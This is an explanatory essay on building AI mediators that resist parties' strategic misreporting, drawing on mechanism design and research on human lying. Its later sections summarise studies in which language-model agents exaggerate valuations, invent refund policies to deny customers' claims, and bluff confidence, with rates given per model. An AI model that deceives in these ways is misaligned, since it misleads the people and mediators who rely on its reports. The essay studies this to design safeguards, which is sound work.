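# Designing AI mediators that resist strategic misreporting by the parties

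## What an AI mediator is told, and what would make honesty rational

An AI mediator is a program that takes the accounts of the parties to a dispute and proposes an outcome. Like a human mediator, it usually starts with almost no information about the case. It relies mainly on the parties for what happened, what each side wants and what each would accept, and each party can gain from a well-chosen lie. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for people who hold private information, addresses this problem by choosing in advance a rule for turning reports into outcomes under which each party does best by reporting honestly. How well this works depends heavily on what the parties are reporting.

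A report here means anything a party tells the mediator, whether a figure, a ranking, a claim of fact or a long story. A misreport is a report that differs from what the party believes, including by omission or exaggeration, and is made to get a better outcome. Honest mistakes are not misreports, so even a perfect incentive for honesty gives the mediator only what the parties believe, which may be wrong.

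Mediators have less power than arbitrators or courts to act on what the parties report. *MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee et al., 2026) gives the usual definition of a mediator as a neutral third party who has no authority to decide and who helps the disputants reach an agreement acceptable to both. Either side can leave the mediation. An arbitrator can impose a decision because the parties agreed by contract to accept it. A court can decide a case without the defendant's consent, compel documents and punish perjury. Someone who misleads a mediator often risks little more than a failed negotiation.

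The same researchers interviewed 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and 5 in the United Arab Emirates, about how they work. Cases often reach them with very little information, so they interview the parties beforehand. Thirteen of the 21 use caucuses, private meetings with one side at a time, in which people admit things they would not say in front of an opponent. Mediators also use caucuses to probe, and one asks parties, "Could you actually pay this?" The mediator has only the party's own answer to rely on, and the party has a reason to shade it. Garcia Ayala and colleagues warn that some parties act in bad faith.

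### Systems in use and under test

Automated settlement is older than language models. Cybersettle, which opened in the United States in the late 1990s and dealt mostly with insurance claims, took confidential money offers from both sides and declared a settlement, typically at the midpoint, once the offers were close enough. Smartsettle, which grew out of an earlier research system called ICANS, handles disputes with several issues. Each party enters how much it cares about each issue, and the program looks for packages that both would prefer to the current proposal. In these systems a report is a number or a set of weights, and the software cannot independently check whether it is true.

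Language models accept ordinary prose, and researchers have mostly tested how well the models handle people. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) used 50 short invented disputes of four messages each, on subjects such as undelivered parcels, barking dogs and refused warranties. For each dispute, OpenAI's GPT-4o and a human annotator chose from a list of 13 kinds of intervention, such as calming the exchange or proposing a solution, and wrote a message to the parties. Evaluators who did not know which was which rated the model's choice of intervention as equal or better in 62% of disputes. That was a thin lead, since they preferred the model's choice in 22 disputes and the human's in 19, with 9 ties. The result for the messages was much clearer, with the model's rated equal or better in 84% of disputes. The human competition was weak, though, because the annotators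 had co-written the paper and had no experience as mediators. The evaluators had no such experience either.

For the problem of misreporting, the study's design matters more than its scores. Some of the disputes depend on conflicting evidence. In one, a party insists that the two agreed on the sale of a computer, and the other denies it. But the dispute consists of four invented messages with no real events behind them, so nobody could have scored whether the mediator believed a lie. Tan and colleagues checked for false statements, but only those the model made up. They also noticed that evaluators marked human messages down for saying who was at fault. The evaluators may well have been right about good manners in mediation, but a test scored that way rewards a mediator for avoiding the question of what happened.

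Hale, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured similar things in *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*. GPT stepped in more often when disputants were frustrated or heading for an impasse, and participants judged its interventions more effective than those of novice human mediators. Researchers have since begun to test how AI mediators handle trade-offs between issues. A mediator could score highly on any of these tests even if a patient liar could steer it to any outcome.

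The most prominent system built for real cases is an arbitration tool. The American Arbitration Association, the largest provider of private dispute resolution in the United States, opened its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. The association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the process, which both sides must opt into. The parties file position statements, evidence and legal authority, then correct the program's summaries of them. The program then analyses the key issues and drafts an award. The parties never see that analysis or the draft. A human arbitrator reviews and revises the draft, then issues the award.

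The AI Arbitrator has little track record. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's review from May, reported that the tool had not produced any awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association advertises decisions 20–25% faster and savings of 35% or more, but its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing. The Association planned to add other types of case during 2026. In June, its page *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* still described a documents-only process.

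The parties' review of the summaries protects each of them if the program misreads a file. It doesn't guard against misleading files, because a party who has submitted a slanted account will gladly confirm that the program has summarised it correctly. Credibility matters even without live witnesses, since a position statement is effectively testimony, a contractor can pad an invoice, and a party can leave an awkward email out of the bundle. The American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator*, a commentary in favour of the experiment, therefore goes too far in arguing that without live witnesses there is no worry about a program judging credibility. The Association's own exclusion of cases with complex factual issues looks like the better safeguard.

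The Resolution Simulator, a companion product that runs on the same technology, takes one party's submission and returns a simulated decision. The Association offers it for planning and settlement preparation, but a party could presumably also run several versions of its story through the simulator and file the one that gets the most favorable decision.

Others give AI a larger or smaller role than the Association does. LawNext's *Is Arbitrus.ai, the First True AI Judge, the Future of Dispute Resolution* (2025) described a system that its maker, Fortuna Arbitration, said could replace human arbitrators and decide within 72 hours for $10,000, compared with an average of $100,000. Lawmakers may not allow that everywhere. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported that the California Senate had approved a bill barring arbitrators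 from delegating decisions to generative AI. More cautiously, human mediators use AI to read documents. The American Arbitration Association's *AI in the Mediation Room* describes a highway dispute in which a mediator had a program digest 60,000 pages and used the result to draft at most ten questions for each side. A claim of more than $34 million settled for $20 million after two days. The article adds that AI cannot evaluate a witness's credibility and leaves that task to the mediator.

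### One dispute, four kinds of report

Suppose a contractor has renovated a homeowner's kitchen. An escrow agent holds the last 100 units of the price and will release them only on a joint instruction or a court order. The homeowner says the work does not match the plan. The contractor says that she asked for the change, that it cost him extra, and that the 100 units are his. They take the dispute to an AI mediator, which will receive four kinds of report.

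What each party would settle for depends on its fallback, meaning what it expects to get without a settlement, net of costs. The contractor expects a court to give him 60 of the 100 units and the case to cost him 15, so his fallback is 45. The homeowner expects to keep 50 and spend 15, so hers is 35. (Both are a little optimistic, so 60 and 50 add up to more than 100.) The fallbacks total 80, which leaves 20 units to share in a settlement. Any deal that gives the contractor between 45 and 65 suits both. The mediator doesn't know either fallback, and each party would like the mediator to believe theirs is high.

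**What each side cares about besides money.** The homeowner has tenants arriving in three weeks and badly wants the defects fixed before then. The contractor wants her to take down the angry review she posted. A mediator who knew this could propose a quick repair in exchange for withdrawing the review. Mediators teach this idea with a parable in which two people fight over an orange, but one wants only the pulp and the other only the rind. The parable assumes that both people are honest, but the one who wants the pulp can claim to want the rind too, then give it up in exchange for a concession.

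Both parties know whether the homeowner asked for the change in a conversation on site, because they were there, but the mediator was not.

Only the contractor knows that the change cost him 30 units. He might say it cost 45, and the homeowner could not tell that this was false.

These reports call for different remedies because the mediator can check them against different evidence. It can compare the two accounts of the conversation and ask for receipts for the 30 units. No document can prove a party's fallback, which is partly a forecast and partly a state of mind. Priorities are even harder to verify, although people do reveal them through the trades they accept. The reports also affect one another. If the homeowner did ask for the change, the contractor has a better chance in court and therefore a better fallback, so a lie about the conversation can help him justify an inflated demand.

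### What a rule can and cannot offer

A mechanism is a fixed rule that turns the parties' reports into an outcome, together with any payments and checks. Under the obvious mechanism for the escrow money, each side reports its fallback and receives that amount plus half of what is left over. If the contractor reports c and the homeowner reports h, he gets (100 + c − h)/2 and she gets the rest. If c and h add up to more than 100, there is no settlement. With honest reports of 45 and 35, he gets 55 and she gets 45.

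Splitting the difference rewards exaggeration. If the contractor claims 55 instead of the true 45, he gets 60. Each unit of exaggeration earns him half a unit, up to a claim of 65, where he collects the whole gain. At 66 the deal collapses and he gets only 45. A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting is each party's best choice when the others are honest, and this one fails for anybody who thinks there is some slack to exploit. Both sides have the same incentive to exaggerate, and together they can lose the settlement. Claims of 56 and 46 add up to 102, which is too much for a deal, so the parties go to court even though they had 20 units to share.

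A second rule, the posted split, fixes the terms before the parties report anything. The mediator announces 55 for the contractor and 45 for the homeowner, asks for their fallbacks, and declares a settlement if both reported figures fit under those amounts. The contractor's report decides only whether he accepts 55. He should accept if his fallback is 45 and refuse if it is 60, and no claim can raise the 55 to 57. Honest reporting is therefore a best choice for him whatever the homeowner reports, true or false. This stronger property is called strategy-proofness. The rule is also individually rational, meaning it leaves neither party worse off than its fallback.

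The posted split is inflexible. Suppose the contractor's fallback were 60 and the homeowner's 30. A deal at, say, 65 and 35 would gain them 10 units in total, but the contractor would turn down 55 and the rule allows no other split. An efficient mechanism reaches a settlement whenever one would benefit both sides, and wastes none of the gain.

An arbitrator can achieve both efficiency and strategy-proofness by awarding 50 units to each side, whatever they report, because no one pays for a court case and no one has a reason to lie. But the rule is not individually rational. A contractor with a fallback of 60 units ends up 10 units worse off than if he had never come, so he would leave if a mediator tried it.

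### The revelation principle

Splitting the difference, the posted split and the imposed half are very simple rules, but a more elaborate procedure could not achieve anything that is impossible for every rule built on honest reports. This result, called the revelation principle, applies to real negotiations that run for several rounds, with stories, threats, bluffs and partial concessions, all of which a language model can take in. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved a version for strategy-proof rules in 1973. Later that decade, several economists, including Roger Myerson, extended it to parties who do the best they can given what they expect of the others.

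Under the revelation principle, if a mechanism achieves an outcome with strategic parties, another mechanism can achieve the same outcome by asking each party for its private information and making it in each party's interest to answer honestly.

1. Take any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, that is, a way of playing for each side that is best for that side given how the other plays. A contractor whose private information is t sends the message s(t), which may be a number, a bluff or ten pages of narrative. The homeowner has a way of playing of her own. The mechanism turns the two messages into an outcome.
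2. Build a new mechanism on top of the old one. The program asks each party for its private information, works out the message that such a party would have sent, and feeds both messages into the old rule.
3. If both parties are honest, the old rule receives exactly the messages it would have received before. The outcome is the same.
4. Now suppose the contractor lies and reports t′ instead of t. The program sends s(t′) on his behalf. But he could have sent s(t′) himself under the old rule, and he chose s(t) because nothing else did better for him. The lie gains him nothing.

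The new mechanism works like a lawyer who knows how to bluff for a client. The client has no reason to deceive the lawyer, because the lawyer will carry out any deception that would benefit the client.

In the escrow example, suppose everyone knows that the contractor's fallback is either 45 or 55, that the homeowner's is either 35 or 45, and that the mediator will split the difference. In one equilibrium, the contractor always claims 55 and the homeowner always claims 45. These are the highest claims that still add up to 100, so a party who claimed less would give up money, and one who claimed more would prevent a deal. The contractor therefore gets 55 every time. The equivalent honest mechanism asks for the true fallbacks, raises them to 55 and 45 itself, and pays out those amounts. This is the same as the posted split, and honesty is safe because the payout doesn't depend on what the parties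 report.

The principle is most useful to a designer for proving that a result is impossible. The designer only needs to check the incentive compatible mechanisms, because if none of them can reach the result, no AI mediator can, however it conducts the conversation.

Much of this depends on two assumptions. The first is commitment, the mediator's ability to follow its announced rule even when it would later prefer not to. In the worked case, suppose both parties truthfully report fallbacks of 45. An even division of the gain would then be 50–50, and a mediator that values fairness might propose that instead of the promised 55. A contractor who expects this will claim a fallback of 55. Commitment is harder under the posted split when the fallbacks are 60 and 30, because the mediator must announce that there is no deal even though it has the information to find one worth 10 units to the parties.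 Human mediators would find that difficult, and language models may break such a commitment in different ways.

The proof also assumes that any party can send any message, and that sending it does not itself make the party worse off. Step 4 depends on this, because it treats a lie to the new mechanism as a message the liar could have sent under the old one. This fails when claims need evidence. If the old rule paid only for costs backed by genuine invoices, a contractor who spent 30 could not have sent the message of one who spent 45. If the new mechanism requires only a stated figure, he can claim 45. The designer then has to require the invoices along with the claim, and the simple form of the principle no longer covers the case. The assumption also fails for people who find lying unpleasant, but this helps the mediator.

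Even where the principle applies, it doesn't guarantee better outcomes, because the honest mechanism reproduces the results of the old one, including the bad ones. If bluffing prevented a third of the worthwhile settlements under the old mechanism, the rules of the honest one will prevent the same third.

Even when honesty is an equilibrium, the parties may not be honest, because lying can be an equilibrium too. Suppose an arbitrator has 100 units to divide and asks both sides whether the homeowner requested the change. If both say yes, the contractor gets 70 and the homeowner 30. If both say no, the contractor gets 40 and the homeowner 60. If they contradict each other, each gets 20 and the remaining 60 go to charity. When each expects the other to tell the truth, both do best by telling it. But suppose the homeowner did request the change, and the contractor expects her to deny it. He would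 get 20 by saying yes and 40 by saying no, so he says no. If she expects him to say no, she does best to say no too. The arbitrator has only their matching accounts to go on, so it awards the homeowner 60.

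## How people and AI agents misreport in negotiations

A party can mislead a mediator by stating something false, exaggerating, leaving something out, or paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Suppose that in the kitchen dispute, the homeowner did ask for the change during a conversation on site. She makes a false statement if she tells the mediator that she never asked. The contractor exaggerates if he says the change cost him 45 units when he spent 30. That is also false, but he can choose how much to inflate the figure. The homeowner omits something if she doesn't mention that the tenants arrive in three weeks while the mediator assumes she is in no hurry. She palters if the mediator brings up the conversation on site and she replies that she signed a plan and the change isn't in it. Her reply is true, but most listeners would take it as a denial.

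*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, from omission because paltering is active and omission is passive. An omission works only while nobody asks the right question, but a negotiator can answer that question with a palter.

Paltering is hard to fit into the theory of honest reporting. In a system like Cybersettle, a party types a number, which either matches what the party believes or doesn't. A language model that reads ten pages of narrative must infer what happened, and its conclusion drives the outcome. If the homeowner's true sentence leads the model to conclude that she never asked for the change, she gains as much as she would have from a false denial. So a palter has to count as a misreport, even though she could defend every word of it. The mediator can partly address this by insisting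 that she answer yes or no to whether she asked for the change. She must then admit the request, dodge visibly or lie outright, and people are more reluctant to lie outright than to palter.

### What a question changes

*Curtailing Deception* (Schweitzer and Croson, 1999) reports two negotiation studies, one with 80 participants and one with 74 pairs. Direct questions were particularly effective against omissions but may have increased outright lies. Rogers and colleagues write that in one simulated negotiation, over a computer with a faulty hard drive, no buyer learned of the fault without asking a direct question. Leslie John's *How to Negotiate with a Liar* (2016) reports that 61% of the sellers who were asked directly admitted the problem, and the rest lied.

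A mediator should usually accept that trade, because a text message could contradict a homeowner who says "I never asked for it" but not one who leaves the conversation out of her account.

The wording of a question also affects how truthfully people answer it. In *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth* (Minson, VanEpps and colleagues, 2018), 101 people played the hiring manager of a consulting firm and met face-to-face with a job candidate who secretly worked for the researchers. The managers' briefing papers said that junior staff had sued the firm over its abusive culture and that complaints had stayed high ever since. Each manager stood to earn an extra dollar if the candidate accepted the offer. When candidates asked a general question about the current culture, 12% of managers acknowledged the complaints. When candidates suggested that there had been no major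 complaints since the lawsuit, 39% of managers corrected them. When candidates asked how many major complaints there had been, which presumes a problem, every manager acknowledged the complaints.

Managers who were asked the general question gave plenty of true information about casual Fridays, free coffee and the new system for tracking complaints. This looks a lot like paltering, although the researchers coded it only as positive information.

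The jump from 12% to 100% is probably larger than a mediator could expect. Only a dollar was at stake, each group had about 33 people, and it is hard to answer "how many?" without conceding that there were some. Minson and colleagues also asked 900 people online about their behaviour at work, such as taking a sick day when they were well. General questions drew no admissions, questions that presumed innocence drew 19%, and questions that presumed guilt drew 28%. The researchers could not check the answers, so some of the extra admissions could be false.

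A further experiment traced the effect to what people infer about the questioner. Someone who asks how noisy the neighbours are seems to know something already and seems likely to press the point. An AI mediator may find that inference hard to preserve. If it asks every contractor how much of the bill is padding, lawyers will soon recognise the question as boilerplate. The last experiment in the series found that people thought worse of a questioner who presumed an uncommon kind of misbehaviour. A mediator can ill afford that, because a party who finds it biased can leave. (Questioning as a way of proving facts comes later, with documents and the burden of proof.)

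### What a lie costs the liar

Some of the sellers and managers gave up money by telling the truth. Economists measure how much people will give up to be honest with a simple experiment, in which participants roll a die in private and receive more money the higher the number they report. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but honest reports from a large group should average 3.5.

*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 experiments, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, in which people privately observed a random outcome, such as a die roll, and were paid according to what they reported. If a die paid one unit per point, people who cared only about money would always report a six. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, which is equivalent to an average report of about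 4.1 on that die. Some people who lied claimed a five, even though a six would have paid more.

A lying cost puts this reluctance in the same units as the money. Let t be the truth, r the report, and m(r) the money that the report brings. The lying cost C(r, t) is the smallest gain that would tempt this person to report r when the truth is t. The person lies if some false report satisfies

m(r) − m(t) > C(r, t).

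Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond found that the data fit best if people dislike lying and also dislike looking like liars. One way to write this is

C(r, t) = k(r, t) + s × [L(r) − L(t)].

Here k is the discomfort of the lie itself, L(r) is the share of liars that an observer would expect among people who report r, and s is how much the person minds being suspected. The second term can explain the fives, because a six is the report that liars like best and so looks more suspicious.

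The used-car experiment by Rogers and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much money people would give up to avoid deceiving someone. Each of 550 online participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start, and could earn a real dollar by selling it. A buyer asked whether the car had ever had problems. Telling the truth gave a 30% chance of a sale. One group could instead lie outright, which raised the chance to 80%, and 55% of them did. The other group could palter, by saying how smoothly the car drove and how well it had started in the cold. This raised the chance to 60%, and 71% of them did it. For someone who cares only about the average payoff, lying was worth 50 cents more than telling the truth, and paltering 30 cents more. So about 45% of people would give up more than 50 cents to avoid lying, but only 29% would give up more than 30 cents to avoid paltering. More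 people chose to deceive when it paid less, because they could do it by saying something true.

Many experienced negotiators admit to misleading the other side. Among 184 executives on a negotiation course, 21% said they told outright lies in some or most of their negotiations, 52% said they paltered (misled with true statements), and 57% said they let false beliefs stand. Nearly a third considered their own paltering honest.

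The claims a mediator receives depend on how a party's discomfort with lying grows with the size of the lie. Under the rule that splits the difference, each unit the contractor adds to his true fallback of 45 earns him half a unit. Suppose he knows that the limit is 65. If any lie, whatever its size, causes him discomfort equal to losing 3, he claims 65, gains 10 and nets 7. If exaggerating by d units causes him discomfort of d²/20, he stops at d = 5, where one more unit would add as much discomfort as gain. He then claims 50, which gains him 2.5 and causes discomfort of 1.25. The first kind of contractor is honest when little is at stake and exaggerates as much as he can when a lot is, while the second kind always exaggerates a little. The mediator sees only the claim, so it can't tell which kind of contractor made it.

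Participants in die-rolling experiments have no opponent and no grievance, so the results may overstate how honest litigants are. A contractor who believes the homeowner has cheated him may feel little discomfort adding 15 units to the bill. Even a very slight aversion to lying can be useful, though, and some of the mechanisms for eliciting facts that both parties know depend on it.

### Lying to a machine, and lying through one

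If people are honest partly because they don't want another person to suspect them, they may be less honest with a program. Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, tested this in two experiments with 866 participants, who could cheat for money when they reported their results to a person or a machine. They cheated about three times as much with the machine, and giving it human features made no difference. Those who faced a person were especially reluctant to report improbably good results, as the second term of the lying cost would predict. In the second experiment, dishonest people preferred the machine when they had the choice. This is a concern for voluntary AI mediation schemes, because the party who proposes the program may be the one more inclined to misreport.

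*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) summarises an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues that points the same way. In it, 3,552 participants played classic bargaining and cooperation games, and those who knew their opponent was a language model were less trusting, fair and cooperative. This is weaker evidence about misreporting to a mediator, because it concerns fairness to an opponent more than honesty towards a mediator.

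People are sometimes more candid with computers, however. In *It's Only a Computer* (Lucas et al., 2014), participants talked to an on-screen interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid of disclosing personal matters, and disclosed more, than those who believed a person controlled it. The results are compatible if shame makes people hide embarrassing truths and also keeps them from telling profitable lies. A contractor might then find it easier both to tell an AI mediator that his firm is nearly bankrupt and to pad his invoice.

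A party can also have an AI agent negotiate for it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) describes experiments in which participants delegated the reporting of die rolls to a program. About 95% of people were honest when they reported for themselves, but only 12–16% were honest when they could set the program a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which never required them to ask for a lie. AI agents were also much more likely than human agents to carry out plainly dishonest instructions. In the kitchen dispute, the contractor would not have to ask his agent to lie, only to get as much as it can.

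### How the rule changes what agents report

An AI agent's report depends heavily on the rule. Hoshino and colleagues tested agents built on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five applicants and five places. Each applicant submitted a ranking, and a fixed procedure matched applicants to places. Every agent knew everyone's true preferences, which made profitable lies as easy as possible to find.

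Under one of these procedures, deferred acceptance, applicants gain nothing by misreporting their preferences. Each applicant applies to its first choice, each employer or school holds on to the best applicant so far, and rejected applicants move down their lists. Places become final only at the end, so an applicant who tries for its favourite first loses no chance at its second choice. In the markets that allow a comparison with earlier experiments on people, the agents submitted honest rankings 95% of the time, against about 55% for people. Under a variant in which lying can sometimes help, the agents were honest 87% of the time and people about 70%. The Boston procedure makes every acceptance final at once, so an applicant whose first choice rejects it may find its second choice full. The agents often misreported under this procedure, and in many cases those that misreported got a better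 place.

People often distrust or misunderstand a rule that makes honesty safe, while AI agents mostly respond to it correctly. The posted split from the kitchen dispute might therefore work better between two agents than between their clients.

The agents may have recognised the rules from their training data, though. The researchers left the names of the procedures and the advice to be honest out of the prompts, but the agents sometimes supplied both in their written reasoning. An AI mediator with a newly invented rule could not count on agents recognising it. Even a well-known rule doesn't always produce honest reports. Top trading cycles is a famous procedure that also makes honesty a best choice, yet Gemini's rankings under it were mostly honest only 70–90% of the time.

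Penalties also reduce misreporting if they change the actual payoffs. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models in six environments, including one that is close to mediation. In that environment, two copies of the same model share 100 tokens, and each has a private valuation. They talk for three rounds, then each reports a valuation to a program, which divides the tokens in proportion to the reports. If both report 10, each gets 50 tokens, but an agent that reports 30 against the other's 10 gets 75. The study counted any overstatement of more than 10% as a lie, and varied the instructions and the penalty for misstatement over 5,400 runs.

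When the instructions required honesty, every model lied in fewer than 5% of runs. When they permitted misrepresentation, the rate at least doubled. The penalty had about twice as much influence as the instructions. When it was so large that lying could never leave a model better off, the five models that reason before they answer almost stopped lying. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, hardly changed, presumably because it wasn't taking the penalty into account. The incentive had little effect on average in the environments where the researchers only described rewards in words, for example by telling a sales agent that each sale earned it 100 points.

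A mediator can't simply fine agents for overstating their fallbacks, because nobody can look up what a contractor, for example, expects from a court. The program in the experiment had each agent's true valuation because the researchers had assigned it. Fines suit claims that somebody can check, such as the 30 units.

### How far agents exaggerate

The models' lies differed in size far more than their frequency would suggest. Claude Opus 4.7 lied in 12% of the token-splitting runs and Llama in just under 10%, usually overstating their valuations by a modest amount. Only 6% of Claude's lies and 1% of Llama's exceeded the truth by more than 200 points. For the other four models, Zaman and colleagues found that 76–100% of lies were that large. Some stated valuations reached a trillion, the highest number the software accepted.

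Proportional division encourages inflated claims because a bigger claim always brings more tokens, and without a penalty an agent has no reason to claim less. When a mediator splits the difference, a claim above 65 destroys the deal, so an agent that knew the limits would have a reason not to go higher. The claims in the trillions therefore reflect a badly designed rule as much as they reflect the models.

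The count of lies also mixes attempts to deceive the other agent with false reports that both agents agreed on. In one published run, two copies of Claude had true valuations of 1 and 80. The first openly said that its value was below 10, and the second proposed that they both state 80 and take 50 tokens each. The first agreed, and the researchers scored its 80 as a lie, although it misled only the program that divided the tokens. A mediator would be in the same position as that program.

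Some exaggeration is predictable enough to undo. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. Suppose a contractor's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and he can't prove the figure. An arbitrator wants to award the true cost, and the contractor wants 12 more. (If he wanted as much as possible, the arbitrator could learn nothing from his unsupported claim.) If the arbitrator believed exact numbers, the contractor would add 12 to his cost. The arbitrator would then learn to subtract 12, and the contractor would add more.

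Crawford and Sobel showed that only vague statements can remain credible in this situation. With a bias of 12, the most informative stable arrangement has two messages, "low" for costs up to 26 and "high" for anything above. The arbitrator awards the midpoint of the reported range, which is 13 or 63. A contractor who spent exactly 26 wants 38, which is 25 away from both awards, so he doesn't care which message he sends. One who spent 30 wants 42, which is closer to 63 than to 13, so he truthfully says "high".

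The language models used a much simpler strategy. Across eight models and 39,569 messages, they generally announced the true number plus their own bias. With no bias, they reported the truth exactly. With a bias of 1 on the 100-point scale, 99.5% of their reports fell within 0.2 of the truth plus 1, even though some prompts stressed honesty. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. When the researchers revealed how many ranges the theory allows, the reasoning models stated a correct range in 20–99% of messages, while the older type of model almost never did.

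This is less reassuring than it sounds, because in a real dispute nobody tells the mediator how far a party's stated wishes exceed the truth. A mediator that took the figure at face value would award too much, by the full amount of the bias. The models may also have meant the number as a request rather than a description. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that vagueness would not have helped the models in their study, because the listener had already learned from the message data how to interpret them. Their results leave open what the same models would do if vagueness did help.

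Coarser reports are harder to correct. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) puts a language model in the role of an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task. The agent knows its chance of success but can report only high or low confidence. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. In the paper's theory, honesty is unstable here because a user who believed the agent was honest would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent could bluff safely.

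Arghal and colleagues calculated that this way of reporting destroyed 68% of the gains from delegation, and that 71% of that loss was information no user could recover, however sophisticated. A mediator can subtract 12 from an inflated number, but cannot tell good cases from bad ones when an agent says "high" in both. Mediators who ask each side whether its case is strong or weak are likely to face the same problem.

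### Which agents lie

Agents that represent companies can have an incentive to deny customers what the company owes them. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents on refunds, security deposits, insurance claims and similar matters. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model a neutral question about what the customer was due. They scored only the cases it answered correctly, so a false denial could not be an honest mistake. The agent then received either a business reason to prefer denial or an explicit instruction to deny the claim and make up an explanation.

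On average, the models lied in about a quarter of cases with only the business reason and in 69% with the instruction. The rates varied widely, as these results for the most sceptical type of customer show.

| Model | Lied with a business incentive only | Lied when instructed to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
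| Grok 4.3 | 26% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 88% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 44% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

Each percentage rests on at most 64 cases, so small gaps mean little. But the gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash's two figures is large, since it rarely lied on its own initiative but nearly always did so on request. To judge how likely an agent is to lie, a mediator would therefore need to know the client's instructions as well as which model the agent runs on.

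The agents usually lied by inventing a policy, such as a rule against refunds on opened packages. Outside debt collection, false policies appeared in 82–96% of the lies analysed, including those the agents were instructed to tell. A mediator can look up a policy, so these lies are easier to catch than a false claim about a fallback option, if someone checks. The customers in the study were also programs, and the researchers varied how readily they checked the agents' claims. Among the 11 models that lied most, agents with only a business incentive lied about as often to trusting customers as to wary ones, but the share of lies that succeeded rose from 18% with wary customers to 58% with trusting ones.

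The table may be a decent ranking of the models' honesty for refunds, but the ranking doesn't seem to carry over to other tasks. Zaman and colleagues ranked their six models in five environments by how much they manipulated when they had permission. On average, the rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order every time. For example, the model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales, though six models are too few for any single comparison to mean much.

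They also found that instructions and penalties affected misreporting most when agents stated valuations or chose actions. When agents made claims about facts, as in sales, how damaging the truth would be mattered most. A sixth environment, with predictions registered in advance, fitted this pattern. The pattern is still tentative because a test that allows for the small number of environments gave a p-value of 0.106, and because a stated valuation is arguably a claim of fact too.

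GPT-5.5 never falsely denied a customer's claim, even when instructed to. But the model that Zaman and colleagues call GPT-5.5 overstated its valuation at least 80% of the time in 29% of the token-splitting conditions, and 97% of its lies were of the enormous kind. The two may not be the same model, because the settings in their paper list it as "gpt-5". If they are, a contractor's agent could report honestly what the change cost but lie wildly about what the contractor would settle for.

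## Reports of what each side would settle for

A mediator that knew the least each side would accept could find a settlement whenever one was worthwhile. Because it has to ask the parties, it needs a rule that makes both sides answer honestly and still reaches every worthwhile settlement. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no such rule exists if participation is voluntary and the process gets no outside subsidy.

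They wrote about a seller and a buyer, but a dispute over a fixed sum has the same structure. In the kitchen dispute, the contractor is like a seller whose lowest price is 45, and the homeowner, who insists on keeping 35 of the 100 units, is like a buyer whose highest price is 65.

### The theorem

The theorem has six premises.

1. Each party knows its own fallback and treats the other's as a random draw from a range in which every value is possible. The two draws are independent.
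2. Given those ranges, a settlement might benefit both sides or might not, and nobody can be sure in advance.
3. Both parties care only about how much money they get on average.
4. Honest reporting is each party's best choice if the other is honest.
5. Each party, knowing its own fallback, expects to do at least as well in the process as by walking away.
6. No outsider adds money.

Under these premises, every mechanism misses some settlements that would have benefited both sides. The result also covers bargaining processes in which the parties misreport, because by the revelation principle, a mechanism with honest reporting can reproduce the outcomes of any equilibrium of those processes.

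The case economists usually work with shows why the theorem holds. In it, each fallback is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so half of all pairs have fallbacks that total less than 100 and could gain from settling. (In a court case, a total above 100 means that somebody is too optimistic, but the theorem uses the parties' own estimates, whether or not they are accurate.) The possible gain averages 16.7 units across all pairs, including those with nothing to gain.

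One rule makes honesty safe and reaches every worthwhile settlement. If the reported fallbacks total 100 or less, each party receives 100 minus the other's fallback. With honest reports of 45 and 35, the contractor gets 65 and the homeowner 55. The contractor's own report decides only whether there is a deal, and he wants a deal whenever 100 minus her fallback is more than his own fallback, which is exactly when a settlement is worthwhile. Each side collects the whole gain of 20, so the rule pays out 120 units, but the escrow account holds only 100. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, base a short proof of the theorem on this rule, because any other honest and efficient rule must give the parties the same average payoffs, apart from a fixed fee or bonus.

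The reason is that honesty has a price. Compare a contractor whose fallback is 45 with one whose fallback is 46. The first could always claim to be the second and would then get the same deals, each worth one unit more to him because he gives up less by settling. To keep him honest, the rule has to leave him better off than the second contractor by one unit times the second's chance of settling. An efficient rule settles 54% of the second contractor's cases, so the difference is about half a unit. Adding up these steps from a fallback of 100 down to a fallback of v gives

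(100 − v)² / 200

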